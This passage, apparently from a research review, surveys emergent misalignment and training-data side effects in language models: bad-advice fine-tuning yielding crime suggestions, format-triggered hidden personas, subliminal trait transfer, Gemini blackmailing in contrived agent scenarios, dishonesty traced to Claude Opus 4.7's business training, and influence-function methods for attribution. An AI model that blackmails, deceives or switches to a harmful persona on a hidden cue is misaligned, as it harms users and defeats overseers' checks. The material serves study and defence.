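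Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one kind of answer in one field, then asked it 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

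Training on wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, whichever field the answers came from, and training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers, which a filter is more likely to miss, had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong ones. Part of that difference may come from the grading, because models trained on cartoonish answers replied with satire more often, and the grader classed satire as incoherent rather than misaligned.

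A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned, so the effect is not simply a loss of the habit of refusing. To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models removed most of the misbehaviour.

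### When emergent misalignment does not appear

A small share of bad examples may have no visible effect. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones. With health advice, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong, while with code it took three quarters. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, though the model's answers to the test questions still showed no misalignment.

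The effect is also easy to reverse, at least on the usual test questions. Training the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code cut its share of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and training it on a similar amount of correct health advice cut the share to 0.5 per cent.

Betley and colleagues found another exception. When users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned, even though the responses contained the same flawed code.

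Some of these successes are partly illusory. Dubiński and colleagues tested such models on the usual questions, then on versions with cues from the training data. They told models trained on code to format the answer like code, and told models trained on teaching requests that the answer was for a class. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model and training data | Usual questions | Questions with cues |
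|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 chat examples | near 0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0 | 7.1 |

Mixing in good data mostly taught the models when to misbehave. Training on good data afterwards worked much better, though a little of the misbehaviour remained. The result for teaching requests may depend on the model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.3 per cent of questions with the same cue.

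The two studies' results seem to conflict on how much insecure code a mixture can contain before the model becomes misaligned. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment at 75 per cent, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none in GPT-4o at 90 per cent without the cue. The most likely reason is that Wang and colleagues filled the rest of the mixture with secure code, while Dubiński and colleagues used helpful answers to ordinary chat requests. The test questions are also chat requests, so the chat examples, unlike the secure code, showed the model how to behave in that situation.

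The effect also depends on the base model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to snapshots of a model from different points in pre-training, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also cites evidence that the measured amount of emergent misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

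### How far a trait spreads

The spread of a trait from one subject to another is fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in other fields, such as cooking. They did the same with sycophantic answers to legal and medical questions. In most cases the rates followed a straight line after a standard transformation:

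$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate at which the model shows the trait in the field its training data covers, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in another field, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time gives unsafe cooking advice 21 per cent of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84 per cent, the cooking rate rises to 42 per cent.

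For a given pair of fields, models from different families lay on roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting mostly moved a model along that line. These changes reduced the spread of a trait only by making the model learn less of it.

Updating only the last three layers of the network lowered the slope for unsafe advice. For example, the slope between medicine and do-it-yourself advice was 0.37 when the researchers updated the last three layers and 0.63 when they updated the first three. But sycophancy appeared in new fields about as often as in the training field, whichever layers they updated. A developer who accidentally trains a model to flatter users about legal questions should therefore expect it to flatter them about medicine and money too.

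The line is less reliable for a model that was not used to fit it. In such tests, it explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy but only 67 per cent of that in unsafe advice.

### Bird names and a nineteenth-century persona

The training data need not contain anything harmful. In another 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, which a toxicity filter would not remove, and the model began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. It stated, for example, that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Betley and colleagues call such effects weird generalisation. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues count six datasets with side effects in the Betley paper. The effects include personas from past eras and a pro-Israel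 slant. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues also generated thousands of datasets with side effects automatically.

Such a persona can stay hidden unless a question asks for a particular answer format. Another dataset from the same paper contained 90 harmless-looking personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among some 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 used an unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, after training on this data, gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question asked for that format, and behaved normally when it didn't.

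They then tried to prevent the effect by adding an instruction to the training prompts to treat the answers as role-play. In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when the instruction was absent at test time. But when it was present, the models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction that shares words with the original but has the opposite meaning.

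### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer one explanation for both the insecure code and the bird names in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, because predicting text requires predicting the people who wrote it or appear in it. In their account, fine-tuning then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is, and the model shifts towards characters who would plausibly have given the response in that example.

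Bayes' rule expresses the idea compactly. For two possible characters A and B, and training examples with prompts $x_i$ and responses $y_i$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}$$

Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the Assistant is a saboteur rather than a careful engineer. Suppose a saboteur would write a given piece of flawed code half the time and an engineer 2 per cent of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds by 25, so three examples raise them to about 16 to 1. A saboteur is also more likely than an engineer to recommend a bank robbery, which explains why the misbehaviour spreads beyond code. Similarly, a person who uses bird names from the 1880s probably lives in that decade.

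If the user asks for flawed code, an honest engineer would write it too, so both probabilities are high and their ratio is close to 1. The example is therefore weak evidence about the Assistant's character, which fits the exception for teaching requests. By the same reasoning, old bird names should have less effect if the prompts asked for the names a nineteenth-century naturalist would have used.

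The formula also suggests why a filter might fail. Suppose a developer deletes every blatant example, but 1,000 others remain that each favour the unwanted character by only 1 per cent, a difference too small for any reader to notice in a single example. Together, they still raise the odds of that character by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000.

Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The toxic persona feature supports the account, because strengthening one internal representation of a kind of character produced many forms of misbehaviour. The reversals between pre-training snapshots are harder to explain this way, since the model would have to lose and regain the association between insecure code and bad character. The results with hidden triggers suggest that a model can learn several characters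 and switch between them in response to small cues in the prompt.

### Number sequences and subliminal learning

Persona selection requires at least a faint connection between the training data and the trait. Cloud and colleagues described a case with no apparent connection. They gave a teacher model a preference for an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out any explicit reference to the animal. A student model fine-tuned on these numbers acquired the preference, an effect they call subliminal learning.

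Their explanation assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, the numerical parameters of the network. A simplified version runs as follows. The teacher acquires its preference through a small change in weights, $\Delta_T$. This alters its outputs on any input by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that still has the original weights takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. Its change in weights is then

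$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's change never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about, so training the student to imitate the teacher on numbers can also move it towards the teacher's animal preferences. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its $J$ is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

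Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats shared starting weights as a requirement. It also reports that shuffling the numbers within responses stopped the transfer, as did rewording responses without changing their meaning.

Newer experiments contradict the strict version of this claim. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every control student did. For those runs, the last column gives the median percentage-point rise in the probability of naming the animal.

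| Teacher and student | Runs above every control (%) | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pre-training data | 37 | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

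Transfer between different models happens, but it is usually weak. In Pythia models, the strongest cases often required training the student for so long that its general command of language got worse. Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, which are much simpler than a position on immigration.

They also found that the order of the numbers matters less in some models than earlier work suggested. They replaced every number in the training sequences with a random one, keeping only how often the biased teacher started a sequence with each number. In Pythia, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer survived, compared with 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. The OLMo result is closer to those for larger chat models, where shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

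Filtering the text cannot reliably stop this kind of transfer, because the signal lies in how often the teacher uses individually harmless numbers. Some developers train a student on the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token. In that setting, preferences passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

### Business training and Claude Opus 4.7

Most of these experiments used a small dataset on a single subject, unlike the varied data used to train a commercial assistant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training leaves strong traces in a model's internal activity, even when the model is processing unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of these traces. Narrowly trained models may therefore show stronger effects than models trained in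 practice.

Side effects also occur with ordinary fine-tuning data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes unintended behaviours in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and traces many similar failures in the open model Tülu 3 to patterns in its training data.

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It discovered that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for the model's successor, Opus 4.8, according to the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic's published report on that model's testing.

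Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a retail business. The company found no clear instances of the concerning conduct that earlier models had shown there. But Opus 4.8 did worse in business than Opus 4.7 because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

Successive models usually differ in more than one component of their training, so comparing these two versions can't isolate the effect of this one. Still, the explanation is plausible, because hard bargaining rewards bluffing and suspicion, and a character who bluffs suppliers may also mislead other people. Removing the training seems to have worked here, but Anthropic removed the whole component rather than just the examples in which the model was dishonest, and the model lost useful skills along with the dishonesty.

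### Swapping and dropping responses in Gemini's training data

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the more selective approach, which keeps most of the data and removes only what seems to cause the trait. The team studied three traits that Gemini models show after SFT:

- Date confusion means doubting that the year is really 2026. The team measured it with 800 requests to summarise documents from that year.
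- Blackmail is the share of runs in which the model, acting as an agent in a contrived scenario, blackmails someone.
- Negative emotion is the intensity of distress that the model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 10.

The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and made four datasets. One kept the original responses, which came from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three replaced these with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, one model per dataset. The team then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each dataset.

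Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the model was trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when the responses came from the original Olmo data, Kimi or GLM. Since the base model and the prompts were identical, the responses must have caused the difference. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team replaced Gemini's own SFT prompts with Olmo's, regardless of which model wrote the responses.

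Next, the team mixed Gemini and Olmo responses at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, while blackmail rose sooner and less evenly. The team then looked for groups of prompts that might matter more, such as the 734 where either model's response mentioned a date and the 540 where either response involved role-play.

For most groups, the team trained on four mixtures. The results for date confusion and the 734 date prompts show the pattern:

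| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Olmo responses | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo responses | Largely absent |
| Olmo responses | Gemini responses | Largely absent |
| Dropped | Gemini responses | Present |

Replacing Gemini's responses to about 7 per cent of the prompts removed the trait, but dropping those prompts hardly changed it. The same was true of blackmail when the team swapped or dropped the role-play prompts. The team calls these groups of prompts sufficient and necessary for the traits. "Sufficient" is right, but "necessary" is too strong, because the traits remained without those prompts.

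Blackmail was also harder to trace to particular prompts. Adding small amounts of Gemini data to the Olmo mixture increased blackmail for almost every group of prompts. Even 89 prompts from a safety dataset that one of the models had refused were enough. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, and that many kinds of response can pass on this tendency.

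### Which explanations the Gemini results weaken

Training Gemini 3 Flash on the Olmo responses removed date confusion and blackmail, so neither pre-training alone nor the Olmo prompts alone can explain those two traits. If either did, the traits would have appeared whichever teacher wrote the responses.

Another possibility is that the SFT data contain nothing relevant to some situations, so the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training. This may explain negative emotion, although responses to frustrating prompts in Gemini's own data could also be responsible. It does not explain date confusion. Neither of the two mixtures without date prompts specified how to handle dates, so a model that fell back on pre-training would have behaved the same way after both. But its behaviour depended on who wrote the other 9,266 responses.

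Google DeepMind counts the results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. But Tang and colleagues found that preferences can pass between models with different starting weights, which weakens that argument. Google DeepMind also points out that the student showed less date confusion than its teacher but more blackmail, which simply copying traits would not produce. This doesn't rule out subliminal learning either, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences can pass on very different amounts of them.

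The swaps are better evidence against subliminal learning as the cause of the date confusion. If Gemini's responses had transmitted the trait through patterns unrelated to their content, replacing any 7 per cent of them should have reduced it by roughly 7 per cent. Replacing the 7 per cent that were about dates nearly eliminated it. Subliminal learning might still contribute to blackmail, since many different responses increased it.

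Two explanations remain, and the experiments do not distinguish between them. One is that mild versions of a trait pass the filter. A response might express slight distrust of a document's claims without mentioning a date, and the model could generalise from that to doubting the year. The other is persona selection. Gemini's remaining responses may together imply a character who would doubt the date, even if no single response shows doubt. Both explain why removing the prompts about dates fails to prevent date confusion, and why the confusion rises smoothly with the share of Gemini responses.

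The results are evidence against the simplest form of persona selection, in which the model recognises itself as Gemini and adopts everything it associates with that name. If that had happened, the three traits would have appeared and disappeared together.

### Choosing a teacher instead of deleting examples

Replacing examples probably works better than deleting them because a replacement gives the model something else to imitate in the same situation. After a deletion, the model has no example for that situation and generalises from the rest of the data, which the same teacher wrote. Chat examples suppressed misalignment on chat questions in a similar way, even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code.

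A developer who finds that a model always favours the migrant centre could delete every answer about immigration from the SFT data. If the same teacher also wrote all the other answers, including those about housing, schools and charity, the model might well still favour the centre. Getting the immigration answers from a different teacher or from people would be more promising. This is an extrapolation, because none of the Gemini experiments measured political positions. It fits the finding by Liu, Xu and colleagues that political leanings pass from teacher to student without any explicit opinion questions.

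A replacement teacher can pass on unwanted traits of its own. In the Gemini experiments, if one teacher showed more of a trait than another, so did its students. That makes it sensible to test candidate teachers for an unwanted trait before using their responses. But a low score for the teacher doesn't guarantee a low score for the student, since the students blackmailed more often than their teachers. Teachers can pass on good traits too, and Google DeepMind notes that once a developer has trained one into a model, for example through reinforcement learning, passing it on to later models becomes easier.

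Deleting data still makes sense when the examples are wrong, and removing a whole source can work, as with Opus 4.8. Where the examples also teach something useful, rewriting them might preserve more of it than deleting them. A negotiation dataset could keep its difficult suppliers and scams but have the assistant win good deals without lying. Anthropic is working on training meant to improve a model's business skills while keeping it honest.

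Whichever method a developer uses, the tests afterwards should include prompts that resemble the original training data. The GPT-4o model whose training data was 20 per cent insecure code passed the usual tests and showed misalignment only when the prompt asked for an answer formatted like code.

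## How do influence estimates trace a behaviour to training examples?

Google DeepMind's team traced date confusion to particular prompts by swapping the responses and fine-tuning the model again on each mixture. This works for a few groups of prompts but not for millions of individual examples. Influence estimates predict the outcome of such experiments without running them. Most methods use gradients, the derivatives used to train the model, but some newer ones compare the model's internal activity.

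### The leave-one-out question

Suppose training on $n$ examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ gives a model the parameters $\hat\theta$, and $f(\theta)$ is a number that measures some behaviour. For the migrant centre, $f$ could be the log-probability of an answer in favour minus the log-probability of an answer against. If training without example $z_m$ would give the parameters $\hat\theta_{-m}$, the effect of removing that example is

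$$\Delta_m = f(\hat\theta_{-m}) - f(\hat\theta)$$

If $f$ is 0.80 with the example and 0.79 without it, $\Delta_m$ is −0.01, so the example made the model slightly more favourable to the centre.

Measuring influence directly takes one extra training run per example. For the 2.27 million examples in Olmo 3's SFT set, that would take about 259 years of computing, even if each run lasted only an hour.

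Training is also partly random. Two runs on the same data in different orders produce different models, and that difference can hide the effect of a single example. Most methods therefore estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average without the example. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead ask how one specific model would have turned out without the example, given the same starting weights and data order. That question has an exact answer because only the data changes.

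### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a technique from statistics into deep learning that avoids the retraining. It starts from a small change in an example's weight. Training minimises the average loss

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

and the derivation then takes four steps:

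1. Give example $z_m$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The new optimum $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ minimises $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z_m,\theta)$. Each example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing it means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$.
2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z_m, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$.
3. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the new optimum is close to the old one. Call the shift $\Delta\theta$. Since $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$, the gradient of $R$ at the new point is about $H\Delta\theta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. Leaving out products of small quantities gives $H\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\nabla L(z_m,\hat\theta) \approx 0$, and therefore $\Delta\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\hat\theta)$.
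4. By the chain rule, the behaviour changes by about $\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top \Delta\theta$.

Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ gives the estimated effect of removing the example:

$$\Delta_m \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z_m,\hat\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss on the example rises fastest. Training on the example moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so removing the example shifts them back along the gradient. The gradient $\nabla f$ is the direction that strengthens the behaviour most. If the shift from removing the example strengthens the behaviour, the example was weakening it.

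The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss rises when the parameters move. One example can barely shift the parameters in a steep direction, because that would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, but it can shift them further in a flat direction. The inverse Hessian therefore shrinks the estimated shift in steep directions and enlarges it in flat ones.

Koh and Liang use a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s to show why the inverse Hessian matters. When they left it out of the formula, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. When they included it, they found that many of those images made recognition worse.

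### Removing one number from a mean

The formula is easy to check on a model with a single parameter. Fit a number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2 and 9 with the squared loss $(\theta - z)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 4. To estimate what happens without the 9, let the behaviour be $\theta$ itself, so that $\nabla f = 1$. The gradient of the loss on the 9 is $2(4-9) = -10$, and the second derivative is 2. The estimate is

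$$\Delta_m \approx \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot(-10) = -1.67$$

so the formula predicts a new mean of about 2.33. The true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, a change of −2.5. The direction is right, but the estimate is only two thirds of the true change.

The same calculation works for any group $S$ of $k$ points out of $n$:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(\hat\theta - z_i), \qquad \text{true change} = \frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{i\in S}(\hat\theta - z_i)$$

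The estimate is too small by the factor $(n-k)/n$, because the formula uses the resistance of all $n$ points although only $n-k$ remain after $k$ are removed. For one example in 10,000, the factor is 0.9999, so the error is negligible. If a developer removes 30 per cent of the data, the factor is 0.7.

For a mean, this error is the same for all groups of a given size, so it does not change which group looks most influential. In a neural network, the error can change which group looks most influential, because examples interact. If a dataset has two near-copies of an answer about immigration, removing one may change little because the model still learns the same thing from the other. Adding up the two small estimates then understates the effect of removing both. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a correction for such groups,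 which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

This limits how well influence estimates can predict the effects of filtering, which usually removes thousands of examples at once. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee report that filtering often had very little effect on behaviours that Olmo learned in SFT.

### Where language models depart from the theory

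The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches such a point, and many parameter settings fit the data equally well. The loss can then be flat or curve downwards in some directions, which makes the inverse of the Hessian meaningless.

The usual remedy replaces $H$ with a related matrix $G$ that has no negative curvature, and adds a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the estimate then describes how the parameters would respond to the example if both they and the model's outputs had to stay close to their present values. It no longer describes the effect of retraining from scratch, which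 could lead to a quite different model.

Koh and Liang tested damping on an image network that had only 2,616 parameters and had not finished training. Their predictions for the 100 most influential examples correlated at 0.86 with the actual changes. They measured those changes by continuing training from the existing parameters rather than starting again, which suits a local estimate better.

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store. Researchers reduce the work by calculating $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ once for each behaviour, then multiplying the result by the gradient of each training example. They still need to approximate the inverse Hessian and compute a gradient for every example. Grosse and colleagues note that computing the gradients alone for a whole pre-training corpus would take as much compute as pre-training. The approach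 is more practical for fine-tuning sets, which are much smaller.

### Comparing gradients directly

The simplest approximation leaves out the Hessian. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows from a single training step. A step of size $\eta$ on example $z_m$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z_m,\theta)$, and therefore changes the behaviour by about $-\eta\,\nabla f^\top \nabla L(z_m,\theta)$. Adding this up over checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, gives

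$$\text{score}(z_m) = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla f(\theta_t)^{\top}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta_t)$$

A positive score means that training on the example strengthened the behaviour. Many researchers use only the final checkpoint and call the method gradient similarity. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also scales the gradients to equal length, so that a few examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

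Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian, so it doesn't account for how much changing each parameter would raise the loss on the other examples. In an invented model with two parameters, the curvature is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and the behaviour depends equally on both. Example A pushes the first parameter with a strength of 3, and example B pushes the second with a strength of 1. Gradient similarity scores them 3 and 1. Dividing by the curvature gives 0.3 and 10, which reverses the ranking.

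LESS, a method Xia and colleagues proposed in 2024 for selecting instruction data, reduces the computation needed to compare gradients. Xiao and Aranguri adapt it to DPO in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 report from the interpretability company Goodfire. They first train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on a random 5 per cent of the preference pairs. At several checkpoints they compute each pair's gradient for the adapter's weights only and rescale it as the training algorithm would. They then compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. Finally, they compare each pair with 150 pairs that display the behaviour and average the scores over the checkpoints. The scores reflect how a small adapter learned from a sample, which may differ from how the full model learned from all the data.

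TRAK, a 2023 method by Park and colleagues, also compresses gradients but keeps an approximation of the curvature. It treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are the compressed gradients. If each compressed gradient has 4,000 numbers, the matrix it must invert has 16 million entries, which is manageable. Because the network is not actually linear and compression adds noise, TRAK averages over several models or checkpoints. For $k$ models or checkpoints, $N$ training examples and $q$ test questions, it needs $k(N+q)$ gradients.

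### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues, working with Anthropic, used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) to keep more of the curvature in models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates this matrix by factorising it into two smaller ones with about 17 million entries each. These define a set of directions in which the weights can move. EK-FAC then measures the actual size of the gradients along each direction, which corrects part of the error from the factorisation.

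EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Its choice of directions also assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different words. They studied only pre-trained models, but later researchers have applied EK-FAC to fine-tuning data.

Fitting the approximation takes a lot of computation but has to happen only once per model. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to scan the training data more efficiently. The first computes gradients only for the 10,000 sequences that share the most distinctive words with the test question. This is much faster, but it excludes examples that express the same idea in other words. The second avoids that bias by storing compressed gradients for many test questions, so that each training gradient can be computed once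 and compared with all of them.

### Unrolling the training run

MAGIC does not assume that training has reached a minimum, and it needs no Hessian of the final loss. It treats the entire training run as one long calculation from the examples' weights to the behaviour, and differentiates that calculation. If $s_t$ is the state of training after step $t$, and $h_t$ is the update that produces the next state from the weighted examples, then

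$$\nabla_w f = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}$$

where $w$ is the list of all the examples' weights. The computation begins with the finished model and the gradient of the behaviour. It then goes back through the run one step at a time, recording how much each example in the batch contributed through that update. The sum over all steps is the exact effect of a tiny change in each example's weight.

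Keeping every intermediate state would take too much memory. *MAGIC* uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which stores a few states and recomputes the others as needed. That paper applied the algorithm to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

The method is exact only for tiny changes. For the mean of 1, 2 and 9, it would again predict 2.33, because it extrapolates from a tiny change to a complete removal. Training also has to be smooth, so that a small change in an example's weight doesn't abruptly change the result. Many standard training set-ups need adjusting to meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training were enough, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. This should be less of a problem in fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model.

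### Accuracy and cost of the gradient methods

Researchers often test these methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each one, and rank the subsets by how much the behaviour changed. The score is the correlation between this ranking and the one the method predicted, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

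*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures for MAGIC and for SPELL, a variant that needs less compute. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model with 92 million parameters on 2,048 passages from children's stories, then measured each passage's influence on 500 test questions. The table shows their results alongside those that Ilyas and Engstrom obtained with Google's Gemma 2B. In both studies, each subset was 1 per cent of the data.

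| Model | Method | Passes back through training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | MAGIC | One per test question | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2B | TRAK and EK-FAC | None | About chance |
| 92M model | MAGIC | 500 | 0.995 |
| 92M model | SPELL | 100 | 0.55 |
| 92M model | SPELL | 50 | 0.39 |

The score falls as more training data is removed. For an image classifier, Chen and colleagues report that MAGIC's score dropped from 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed to 0.78 with 5 per cent.

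The comparison puts TRAK and EK-FAC at a disadvantage because it tests predictions about one specific training run, whereas those methods predict average behaviour over many runs. Random subsets also tend to have similar effects, which makes them difficult to rank. Finding the examples with the largest effects is easier, and EK-FAC can be useful for that even if it scores poorly in this comparison. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that gradient similarity identified these examples almost as well as EK-FAC and was much faster.

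For each behaviour, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model. On a single test image, TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC. But those methods can add further test questions in little extra time, so MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 questions.

Tracing values may take less compute than these figures suggest. One pass back through training can estimate influence on a weighted sum of any number of measurements, a principle SPELL also uses. A stance score averaged over 50 questions on immigration is such a sum, so it needs one pass instead of 50. Scores for the eleven topics in *Value Drifts* would need eleven passes, which would take as much compute as 33 to 55 training runs. That is demanding for a large model but feasible for a small one.

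### Using activations in place of gradients

A model's activations are the numbers its layers produce while it reads or writes text. Comparing activations does not require computing gradients. Xiao and Aranguri developed a method based on such comparisons for a problem in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with harmful requests that it had refused after SFT, but only if the requests included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

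They first represented the change in behaviour as a vector. For each of 150 such requests, they had the SFT model read the response from after DPO and the one from before it, averaged its activations over each response, and subtracted. The average of these differences is the behaviour vector $v$. Next, they processed each preference pair in the same way and scored it by

$$\text{score}(x, y_w, y_l) = \cos\big(v,\; a(x,y_w) - a(x,y_l)\big)$$

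where $a(x,y)$ stands for the average activations on prompt $x$ and response $y$. The highest-scoring pairs mostly had a preferred response that complied with a harmful request and a rejected response that refused. Adding $v$ to the SFT model's activations also made it comply more often, but only when the request included a formatting instruction. The vector therefore captured the specific behaviour and not just harmful content.

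For the migrant centre, a developer could build $v$ from answers for and against it, then look for preference pairs that differ in the same way. The score measures this resemblance but doesn't estimate how training on the pair would change the model's parameters.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine the two approaches. They keep the influence function but replace the behaviour $f$ with the strength of a concept in the model's activations:

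$$f_v(\theta) = v^{\top} a_\ell(x;\theta)$$

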